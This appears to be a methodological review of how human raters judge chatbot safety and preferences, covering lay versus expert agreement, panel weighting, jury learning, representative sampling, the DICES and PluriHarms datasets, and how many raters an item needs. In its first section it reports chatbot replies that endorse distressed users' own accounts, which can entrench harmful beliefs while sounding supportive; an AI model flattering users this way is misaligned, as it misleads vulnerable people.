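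*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay and expert ratings of chatbot replies to people in distress. A model answered each of 30 Reddit posts three times, once in its default style, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Each of 94 US adults rated the three replies to one post, which gave about three ratings per reply. Two people from a university's professional counselling programme independently rated 60 of the 90 replies. All raters looked for three kinds of behaviour: comforting the user, offering another view of the situation, and endorsing the user's own account of events or of other people.

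| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) | Lay majority noticed it when both experts did | Lay majority found it absent when both experts did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Offering another view | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts found. These misses matter because endorsement can entrench a harmful belief while sounding supportive. Lay raters also rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend replies contained more endorsement.

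However, the experts are an unreliable standard for endorsement, since the kappa among them was only 0.40. Agreement between the average lay rating and the average expert rating was about the same, at 0.41. The 60% detection rate is also based on only 30 cases, so its 95% interval runs from 42% to 75%.

If a developer accepts the experts' shared judgments as correct, these rates give separate weights for the lay majority's two answers. An answer of "present" multiplies the odds of endorsement by 0.60/0.14, or 4.3, and "absent" divides them by 0.86/0.40, or 2.2. A lay majority's "present" is therefore stronger evidence than its "absent".

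In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated ChatGPT best for accuracy, completeness and urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably and barely distinguished between them. They also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. The lay group was small and had an average age of about 25, so other patients might judge differently. But a developer who used only the lay ratings would have had little basis for choosing the most accurate chatbot.

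Experts are not always necessary. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943. Alpha was only 0.486 for whether an answer contained a factual error. The beginner found errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. A beginner would have been enough to pick the better answer in this study, where the gap in quality was large, but not to identify factual errors. The advanced evaluator reported fewer chatbot errors than the beginner, which is a reason to test raters' accuracy instead of inferring it from seniority.

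Experts and laypeople can also agree. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) asked therapists and general users to rate answers from language models and from licensed therapists. Participants rated the models' answers higher but still preferred to seek help from a human therapist. The therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information.

### Buying cheap and costly labels

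Expert labels cost more, so a developer may want to train a model on a few expert labels and many cheaper ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on questions with known answers. Their costly labels were the correct answers, priced at $1 each in a notional currency, and their cheap labels came from a small language model and were priced at $0.10. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap labels and then on costly ones.

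| Budget | Best purchase | Name of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $64 | Only cheap labels | Quantity-dominant |
| $256 to $512 | Many cheap labels and some costly ones | Mixed |
| $1,024 or more | Only costly labels | Quality-dominant |

With a small budget, a developer can't buy enough cheap or correct labels to teach the model the task, but cheap labels improve it more per dollar. With a medium budget, the developer does better to buy both, starting with enough cheap labels to bring the model close to the best it can do with them and then spending the rest on correct labels. With a large budget, correct labels alone are enough.

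These boundaries are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2024, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on one test after only ten correct labels, so cheap labels never became worthwhile. The study also provides little evidence about lay raters. A larger model may overcome a small model's mistakes more easily than mistakes that many people share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### TASTE and the filtering of expert judgments

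Experts can disagree so much that their individual ratings are barely usable. Baig, Joren and Benton faced this problem in *TASTE* (Anthropic, August 2026), when they built a benchmark of judgments about AI safety research. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. A language model wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence in each set of three as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

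To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues paired proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs, each labeled with one researcher's preference. They estimated that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A more common measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best language model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels.

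To measure the effect of discussion and confidence, they compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. This check is sound because two people who merely talk each other into the same view do not become more likely to agree with outsiders.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
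| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels together | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when discussion was combined with strong confidence. Discussion may have improved some judgments, since 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9% because someone did not know about earlier research. It may also have taught researchers when to be confident. A researcher who hears a good objection from a colleague can keep the same score but state lower confidence, which removes the pair from the filtered data without improving any judgment. The drop in agreement at weak and medium confidence fits this explanation, though it could be chance.

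Baig and colleagues tested whether simple averaging would work as well as discussion. Averaging two partners' scores from before they talked gave 57% agreement, compared with 68% for scores given with strong confidence after discussion. But with only 44 and 58 comparisons, this 11-point difference has a standard error of about ten points. A better test would use the same pairs of proposals before and after discussion, regardless of the researchers' stated confidence.

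The filters also affect whose views the benchmark contains. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels, three together set 79, and four set none. Filtering by confidence therefore gives more weight to raters who feel sure, whether or not they are right. The filters probably also remove many of the disagreements that matter most to the field. Of the 129 disagreements that a language model classified from the discussions, 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views on how to value importance, tractability and novelty. The 77% figure describes pairs with an unusually clear winner, so it does not measure how often safety researchers agree about research.

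### Whether experts should count for more on questions of value

Many safety questions are partly about values, such as how much risk a chatbot may let an adult take. The argument for giving experts more weight on these questions has four premises:

1. Some answers to questions of value are better than others.
2. Training or experience makes some people more likely to find the better answers.
3. A developer can identify those people.
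4. Getting better answers matters more than giving everyone an equal say.

The mathematics of weighting assumes that some answers are better than others, so it cannot support that claim. Nitzan and Paroush assume raters with "identical objectives", and *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* assumes that they share "a common system of norms". Two raters who disagree about how much pain relief is worth a given risk have different objectives, so neither has an accuracy $p$ to put into the formula. Some answers are plainly worse under any theory of ethics, such as one that encourages a suicidal teenager, but lay raters nearly all agree with the experts in these cases, so weighting changes nothing. The argument for weighting has to work for contested items, where the claim that one side is mistaken is much harder to defend.

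Experts have relevant skills. An ethicist may notice that two rules conflict, and a clinician may foresee how a vulnerable reader will take a sentence. People who work on a company's policies learn to apply them consistently. But noticing a consideration is different from deciding how much it should count. Clinicians from different schools of thought can notice the same things and still reach opposite conclusions, as the earlier study of mental health chatbots found. Work experience can also distort judgment. For example, a doctor in a poisons unit sees people harmed by bad advice but rarely meets anyone helped by frank advice.

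Identifying the better judges is harder still. Shapley and Grofman offer three ways to define a rater's competence. The first uses the rater's track record on questions whose answers later became known, which works for forecasts and exam questions but not for moral judgments. The second treats whatever most of a very large population would choose as the correct answer. On questions of value, this gives the most weight to the most conventional raters. A rater who sides with the minority on 60% of the test items would have an accuracy of 40% and a weight of −0.41, so each of their votes would count against the answer they chose. The third has experts rate each other's competence, but on questions of value their ratings may only reflect whether they share an outlook.

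The one exception is when raters judge how a written policy applies to an item. The people who wrote the policy can then answer test questions, and a developer can score everyone else against their answers. These scores measure skill at applying the policy, so a high score is no reason to let a rater decide what the policy should be.

The remaining premise is that good answers matter more than an equal say. Critics can object that people who have to live with a model's behaviour have an equal claim to influence it, and that knowing more about drugs doesn't make someone's interests count for more. Defenders can reply that societies already let specialists decide which medicines to approve. But medicines regulators generally have to follow published laws and give reasons, and people can challenge their decisions, while nobody outside the company can challenge a hidden weight in a training pipeline.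 Equal votes, however, don't give the public an equal say if the panel is unrepresentative, so fairness also depends on who sits on it.

The weakest part of the argument is identifying the better judges. Even someone who believes in moral expertise has no good way to estimate $p$ for a contested question of value, and without $p$ any extra weight is arbitrary. Equal votes are a better default. Experts can still contribute by telling the panel about relevant facts and considerations before it votes. This lets them persuade other raters without having extra weight in the vote, although their choice of what to mention will influence the result.

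### A medical safety item in two parts

Suppose a user with back pain asks a chatbot whether they can take one more painkiller tablet than the packet allows, just for one night. The chatbot replies that this is unlikely to harm a healthy adult and lists the people who should not do it. Raters asked whether the reply is "safe" have to judge both how often such advice causes harm and how much harm is acceptable. A developer can ask these questions separately, with a different panel for each. The numbers below are invented.

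Three pharmacists answer the factual question of whether the reply would seriously harm more than 1 in 10,000 of the people who followed it. On similar test questions their accuracies were 85%, 80% and 75%. The most accurate pharmacist says yes, with a weight of 1.73. The other two say no, with a combined weight of 1.39 + 1.10 ≈ 2.48. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the pharmacists err independently, the difference in weight gives a 68% probability that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000.

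A panel of 1,000 adults, each with one vote, then states the highest risk of serious harm at which such a reply would be acceptable, given the pain relief it offers.

| Highest acceptable risk | Share of the panel |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| No risk at all | 15% |

If the true risk is slightly below 1 in 10,000, 65% of the panel would accept the reply. If it is slightly above, only 35% would. Weighting these figures by the pharmacists' probabilities gives

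$$0.68 \times 65\% + 0.32 \times 35\% \approx 55\%.$$

The developer would learn more from further evidence about the drug than from a larger public panel. Settling the factual question would move the 55% figure to either 65% or 35%, whereas the sampling error from a panel of 1,000 is about 1.5 points. If the pharmacists had voted on whether the reply was safe, their answers would also have reflected their own tolerance for risk, which the developer could not have separated out.

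*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* similarly separates, in its mathematics, the preferences of a decision maker from the competence of the consultants who advise them. The separation is never perfect, because someone has to decide which injuries count as serious, and people's answers about small risks depend on how the question presents them. Splitting every item this way would be expensive, but the limits set by the public panel could apply to many replies about medicines with similar benefits. The pharmacists would then need to assess only the risk of each new reply.

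### Jury learning

When a question of value can't be reduced to a risk limit, a developer can at least be open about whose votes count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for this, which was tested on toxic comments. The developer specifies who should sit on a jury, typically of 12 people, for example six women and six men. The system then predicts how those jurors would vote on a new comment.

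Gordon and colleagues trained a model on about 108,000 comments, each scored for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280 raters whose backgrounds the dataset records. The model predicts each person's score from the text, the person's other ratings and the groups they belong to. For each new comment, the system draws many juries of raters with the make-up the designer specified, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. It also reports how often juries of the same make-up would have reached a different verdict. The designer can ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

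The number of seats a group receives sets its weight in a way that anyone can understand. If a group makes up 10% of the raters and receives six of the 12 seats, each of its members has nine times the influence of a rater outside the group. The designer can also vary the seats by topic, such as reserving four for women when a comment concerns women's rights, or giving more to doctors with particular training when the task is a diagnosis.

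Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the dataset's raters. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the result doesn't show that the new classifications were better, since no correct answer exists to check them against.

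The jurors' votes are a model's predictions, and the people themselves never see the comment. On the scale from 0 to 4, the predictions were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Taking the median over many juries protects the verdict against errors about a few people, but less so if the model is wrong about most of a group in the same way. Gordon and colleagues leave the allocation of jury seats to the practitioner. In their example, the owner of a social network invites community members to try different juries and agree on one.

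## Who sits on the panel and how much group differences matter

The designer of a simulated jury can choose how many seats each group gets, but a real panel consists of people who happened to sign up. If the goal is to estimate a population's view or label distribution, the result depends on how closely those people resemble the population.

### Large panels and representative panels

A large sample can be badly misleading, as surveys of Covid-19 vaccination show. Their estimates can be checked against health authorities' counts of people who had received a dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined two large US surveys from early 2021. One reached people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May it put uptake at 70%, according to Harvard (2021), when the official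 figure was 53%. The other, run by the Census Bureau, was 14 points too high.

A random sample of 250,000 people would have had a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points. The 17-point error came from who answered, so collecting more answers the same way would not have reduced it. A random sample of nine people has a standard error of about 17 points. This fits the researchers' statement, quoted by Jesus College, Oxford, that the Facebook answers were no more reliable than those of 10 randomly selected people.

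Weighting the answers doesn't always help. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the weighted results of two surveys in India, an online survey of about 25,000 people and a designed survey of about 2,700. The larger survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average, and the smaller one by 14.

Paid raters still choose whether to join a panel. If people who enjoy using chatbots are more likely to join, and also prefer different answers from other people, recruiting thousands more raters in the same way will shrink the margin of error but leave the bias unchanged.

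### Quotas, strata and reweighting

In a stratified sample, researchers divide the population into groups and draw people at random from each. This requires a list of the population, which companies that hire raters rarely have. They usually set quotas instead, reserving a number of places for each group and filling them with volunteers. This gives the panel the intended mix of groups, but the people within each group have selected themselves rather than been drawn at random.

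Researchers can also correct the panel's mix after collecting ratings by weighting each group to match its share of the population, which is called post-stratification. In the invented example below, 200 people judge whether a reply is unsafe.

| Age | People on the panel | Share who say "unsafe" | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 120 | 50% | 30% |
| 35–54 | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| 55 and over | 20 | 20% | 40% |

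Of the 200 people, 82 say "unsafe", or 41%. Reweighting gives

$$0.3 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 32\%.$$

The correction reduces precision, because each person over 55 now counts as much as eight people under 35. The standard error is 4.2 points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample of 200.

Adding more traits soon leaves too few people in each group. Three age groups, two sexes, four regions and three levels of education make 72 combinations, or cells, so a panel of 200 has fewer than three people per cell. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with this in two steps, which *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) describes. A multilevel model first predicts the answer in each cell from its traits, and the analyst then averages the predictions using the cells' known sizes:

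$$\text{population estimate} = \sum_c w_c \, \hat{y}_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the share of the population in cell $c$ and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted answer there. The model uses partial pooling, as PEBS does for individual raters, so the estimate for a cell with only two people stays close to what the model expects from similar cells.

Both methods assume that the people who joined from each cell resemble those who didn't. If the over-55s on a rating site are unusually comfortable with technology, counting them eight times as heavily gives more weight to people who differ from most others their age.

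Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a method of this kind to rank 28 language models. They work for Prolific, the recruitment site that supplied the 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant chatted with two models at once and compared them. A Bradley–Terry model that allows ties gave each language model an overall score, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population. Because the model adds the adjustments together, they needed only the share of each group, not of every combination of groups.

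On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Ranks exaggerate small differences, since many of the lower-placed models had nearly the same score. But that problem affects all three traits, so the larger shift for age is probably real. A panel of mostly young people would have produced a different ranking.

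### What the DICES studies found

Google collected the DICES safety ratings in three rounds. In the first round, about 40 people answered 24 safety questions about each of 990 conversations. A second pool rated the same conversations four months later. Each of these two pools had 96 people from the United States and India, and 19 people took part in both.

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) report in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* that raters in the second round split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. If the population is evenly divided on such a conversation, the majority label from three raters is no better than a coin toss.

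Aroyo and colleagues compared groups by measuring how much two raters from the same group differed in their answers about the same conversation. Two American raters typically gave different answers to about one of the 24 questions, and two Indian raters to more than two. Women's answers were also more alike than men's.

The gender difference came almost entirely from India. The average distance was 0.029 between American women and 0.031 between American men, but 0.047 between Indian women and 0.085 between Indian men. The Indian difference depended heavily on one of the two recruitment platforms, which supplied only 12 Indian raters in total. The average distance between Indian men was 0.123 on that platform and 0.056 on the other. A few unusual people may therefore account for much of the apparent gender difference.

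The second round could have shown whether such differences last, but the published comparison of the two rounds covers only the 19 people who took part in both. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Even if that person had rated all 990 conversations, those contradictions would make up 13% of their answers.

The third round produced the smaller collection, in which 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. Google wanted a more balanced panel this time, so it recruited only Americans and aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. The quotas were hard to fill, and after Google removed raters for poor work, the panel had 12 Asian millennials but only two White ones.

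Raters from different ethnic groups disagreed sharply about some conversations in this round. In one, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They picked the example to illustrate a difference, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

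Across all three rounds, ethnicity and gender had little effect alone in their statistical model but strong effects together. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Age also mattered in the model, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its discussion describes younger raters as more likely to say "unsafe", while in one of its results each older generation gave 35% fewer "safe" ratings.

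In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed the 350 conversations differently, dividing each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. They measured both with versions of Krippendorff's alpha. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test each result, they randomly shuffled the raters' backgrounds many times and checked how often the shuffled data gave an equally extreme value.

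| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Ethnicity made a significant difference on its own, but age and gender did not. The ethnicity effect arose mainly because Latine raters agreed with each other more than chance would explain. Only two results in the main table for this dataset remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and one of them, the ratio for White men, is based on nine people.

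These studies provide little replication. Women agreed with each other more than men did on the 990 conversations, but slightly less on the 350 conversations. This would be expected if a few Indian men produced the first result, since the later panel was entirely American. The two analyses that found effects of ethnicity and gender together both used the 350 conversations, so they are not independent. Homan and colleagues also found much larger differences between ethnic groups in the third round than in the first, and suggest that the third round's more harmful conversations were the reason. But the raters also differed, because the first round recruited in India as well as the United States.

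The most consistent pattern is geographical. Prabhakaran and colleagues also examined D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated social media posts for offensiveness. North American raters again agreed with each other more (0.143) than raters from the Indian cultural region did (0.103). Agreement was very low in both groups, so knowing where a rater lives does little to predict how they will judge a particular post.

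### How groups can differ when membership predicts little

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct estimate of how much a rater's background explains their harm ratings. The researchers collected 15,000 ratings by having 100 Americans score the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline. They also recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, including values, moral attitudes and empathy, and condensed the psychological measures into three factors.

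| What the model used | Variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their interactions | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt, such as the kind of harm | 27.3% |

Raters who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm scores, as did frequent social media users. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower scores.

Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much of the variation, because most of it comes from the prompts. A trait stays the same across all of a person's ratings, so by itself it can explain only differences in severity. In the invented pilot used earlier to introduce variance components, severity accounted for 150 of a total variance of 950, so even a trait that predicted severity perfectly would have explained only 16% of the variance.

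The 2.3% may still be too high. The model that produced it had a term for each prompt but none for each rater, so it counted 150 scores from one person as 150 separate pieces of evidence about that person's traits. With only 100 people, 13 traits unrelated to harm would explain about 13% of the differences in severity by chance. If severity accounted for 16% of the variance, as in the pilot, that would be about 2% of the total. Severity's share may differ in PluriHarms, but this calculation is a reason not to read much into the 2.3%. Raj's test on PRISM, described earlier, also found that demographics barely predicted how people use a rating scale.

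Weak prediction of individuals is compatible with a reliable difference between groups. Suppose two equally large groups score a prompt for harm, with averages of 55 and 45, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 30. With 500 people from each group, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of 1.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Yet group membership explains only 2.7% of the variance:

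$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 30^2} = 0.027.$$

In a pair with one person from each group, the person from the stricter group gives the higher score only 59% of the time. Averaging over 500 people removes most of the variation between individuals and leaves the difference between groups, but a prediction about one person is subject to all of that variation.

In the same example, if 80% of the panel comes from the stricter group instead of 50%, its average is 53 instead of 50. This 3-point error is the difference between the groups (10 points) multiplied by the error in the panel's mix (0.3), and adding more raters in the same mix does not reduce it. It would matter for a model close to a pass mark but hardly at all otherwise. A designer can do the same multiplication for any trait to decide whether it is worth a quota.

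A person's own ratings predict their judgments much better than their background does. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts, its predictions for 50 new prompts were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when they gave it the panel's average scores instead.

### Whose preferences the public datasets record

PRISM was an early attempt to collect preferences from a broad population. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 English-speaking participants, including census-representative samples from the United States and Britain. They discussed topics they chose with language models and rated the answers without guidelines on what makes an answer good. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater.

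Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired people through a data-labelling company to choose the best of four replies.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
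| People in balanced samples | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The balanced samples in both datasets match the population on age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM calls its balanced samples representative, but Zhang and colleagues avoid the word for theirs, which don't match the population on education or region. PRISM also has few people from most countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset for the same purpose, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and for country samples that are too small to train a model on.

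PRISM also lacks shared prompts, so a difference between two groups' ratings may reflect what they asked about. Community Alignment avoids this problem for the prompts that at least ten people judged.

In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the same five countries. Participants chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. Three of the replies deliberately expressed different values, for example by offering a grieving person religious comfort, secular comfort or a mixture of the two. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a panel that fills its quota for India or Italy with a handful of people will miss much of the range of preferences there.

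A representative panel can still produce unrepresentative data if its members have to choose among answers that are too similar. When Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models the same questions in English, the values in their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. Someone who wants such a reply cannot express that by choosing among the four. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

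Petrova and colleagues had a similar problem with safety judgments. Their participants chose a clear overall winner in 90% of comparisons, but 65% of their judgments about trust, ethics and safety were ties. Most participants had asked for ordinary information, and such conversations give raters from any group little to compare on safety.

### Recruiting by demographics, values or experience

If a panel's job is to apply a written policy, raters' knowledge of the policy matters much more than their backgrounds, and recruiting a more balanced panel would not teach them the policy. In DICES, the majority label from the 104 remaining raters differed from that of Google's safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues report that in most of these cases the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe".

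The reasons for recruiting by demographics are mainly practical when a panel is meant to represent a population. People can state their age in seconds, and the census provides the population shares needed for reweighting. Outsiders can also check a panel's demographic make-up more easily than its members' psychological scores. Aroyo and colleagues also argue that demographics stand in for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

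Demographic categories are often a poor stand-in for raters' views, because the members of a group differ so much. The Asian women in DICES agreed with outsiders more than with each other, so one of them could not have represented the rest. A category can also hide opposite tendencies. The third round's quotas counted Asian raters as a single group, although Homan and colleagues found that South Asian and East Asian women differed from White raters in opposite directions. A panel with the right number of Asian members could therefore still be too strict or too lenient, depending on which Asian raters it included.

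Measuring values directly should avoid this, since two people of the same age and ethnicity may disagree about religion or personal freedom. The survey in five countries supports the idea, because people in the same country preferred replies with quite different values. But the evidence that questionnaires capture the relevant values is weak. In PluriHarms, the traits explained only 2.3% of the variance, even though they included measures of values, moral attitudes and empathy. The census doesn't record values, so a designer who sets quotas for them has to take the population shares from another survey. By choosing which values to measure, the designer also decides which disagreements count.

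The reason to recruit people who have experienced a harm is that they may notice what others miss, as the Black raters perhaps did in the conversation about lynching. Experience of online abuse was also among the strongest predictors in PluriHarms. But experience doesn't always make people stricter. Homan and colleagues cite a study of 17,280 raters in which those who often saw others being targeted were less likely to call a post toxic. People can also take a harm seriously without having suffered it. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images, and the participants consistently thought the images would harm others more than themselves.

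Wang and colleagues sought raters with varied experience by recruiting from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. They stated that they were not trying to represent the population. This is a sensible way to discover kinds of harm, because one rater who explains an overlooked problem is valuable even if few people share their view. Researchers would need to reweight the same panel to estimate what share of the public objects to an image.

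Demographic quotas with reweighting are the better choice for estimating public opinion, because reliable population figures exist for demographics but not for values or experience. Each rater's values and experience are still worth recording, so that the designer can check whether they explain disagreements that demographics do not. To look for harms, a designer should recruit people with relevant experience and ask for their reasons as well as their ratings. In either case, a group needs enough members to show how much they differ among themselves, and the nine White men and nine Asian women in DICES were too few for that.

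## How many raters a single judgment needs

Most preference and safety items receive far too few ratings to compare groups of raters. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers collect one to five ratings per item. That can be plenty for a question with a correct answer, but it is too few for most questions about what a population thinks.

### Where the custom of three to five raters came from

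Much of the case for small panels goes back to two papers from 2008. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to label text that experts had already labelled. They collected ten ratings per item on five tasks. For scoring the emotions in news headlines, the average of four non-experts agreed with the experts as well as one expert did overall, but the number needed varied by emotion. Two people were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven, surprise took nine, and even ten were not enough for fear.

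Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, supplied the mathematics. If each of K raters is right with probability $p$, and K is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j > K/2} \binom{K}{j} p^j (1-p)^{K-j}.$$

Three raters who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time, so a fourth or fifth rater adds little. If each is right 70% of the time, three reach 78.4% and five reach 83.7%. This calculation assumes that every item has one correct label, that all items are equally hard, and that raters err independently. Sheng and colleagues expected the last assumption to fail in practice.

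Later studies kept the small panels, often for weaker reasons. *ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023) used three raters for AI-generated images after a trial in which ten people rated 15 images. The average score stayed near 0.70 regardless of panel size, while Krippendorff's alpha fell from about 0.70 with three raters to 0.64 with ten. Neither result shows that three raters are enough. The average over 15 images can stay the same while the scores of individual images change. Alpha measures how well single raters agree, so there is no reason to expect a larger panel to raise it. By the Spearman–Brown formula, those two alphas imply a reliability of about 0.88 for the average of three ratings and 0.95 for the average of ten.

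The custom continues in 2026. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech, calls three raters the "practical minimum" for a stable estimate of alpha. *SHOE* (2026), which tests a metric for computer vision, justifies using five raters because their average has a standard error of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.48, so two items must differ by about 0.9 points, nearly a quarter of the scale, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

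In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) found 20 papers that used human evaluation, but only four reported how many ratings each image received. They also collected 60 ratings each for 13 photographs and for 13 images that a model had generated from the same captions, then repeatedly drew smaller panels from the 60. With few ratings per image, the generated images were rated as matching the captions better than the photographs in some draws, the opposite of the usual result.

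### Finding the majority view

The same formula applies to a contested item, but $p$ is now the share of the population that prefers the more popular answer. The calculation assumes that raters are a random sample of a large population, choose independently, and must pick one of two answers. The table shows how often the panel's majority matches the population's.

| Split in the population | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 41 raters |
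|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80/20 | 90% | 94% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70/30 | 78% | 84% | 92% | over 99% |
| 60/40 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75% | 90% |
| 55/45 | 57% | 59% | 63% | 74% |

If people split 60/40 on an item, a single rater chosen at random would give the majority's answer 60% of the time. Using the majority vote of three raters triples the cost and adds less than five percentage points.

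If people split 55/45 on an item, a developer would need about 163 raters to identify the majority view 90% of the time. This is rarely worth paying for, because recording that the item is close to evenly split is more useful than knowing which side is slightly larger.

### What a unanimous vote proves

Three raters all agree on a 60/40 item 28% of the time and on a 90/10 item 73% of the time. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds, more than a quarter of its unanimous items are contested 60/40 items.

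To treat unanimity as evidence of consensus, a developer needs a panel large enough that dissenters would probably have appeared in it. If a share $d$ of the population disagrees with an answer, the chance that $K$ random raters include none of them is $(1-d)^K$. For $d$ = 10%, this chance falls below 5% only when $K$ reaches 29. Ruling out 30% dissent by the same 5% standard takes nine unanimous raters. Three unanimous raters can't rule out even majority dissent, because if 60% of the population disagrees, a panel of three will still miss all the dissenters 6.4% of the time.

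### Estimating a share or comparing two groups

If the target is the label distribution, the panel has to estimate the size of the split as well as its direction. For a random sample, the number of raters needed to estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence is

$$K = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

Estimating a share near one half with a margin of 10 points takes $3.84 \times 0.25 / 0.01$, or about 96 raters. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to 384. A share near 10% takes about 35 raters for a 10-point margin. The size of the population doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the panel. With five raters, the same formula gives a margin of 44 points, which is almost no information about a divided item. Average scores on a fine scale need fewer raters. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, 9 to 13 raters would have given a reliability of 0.8.

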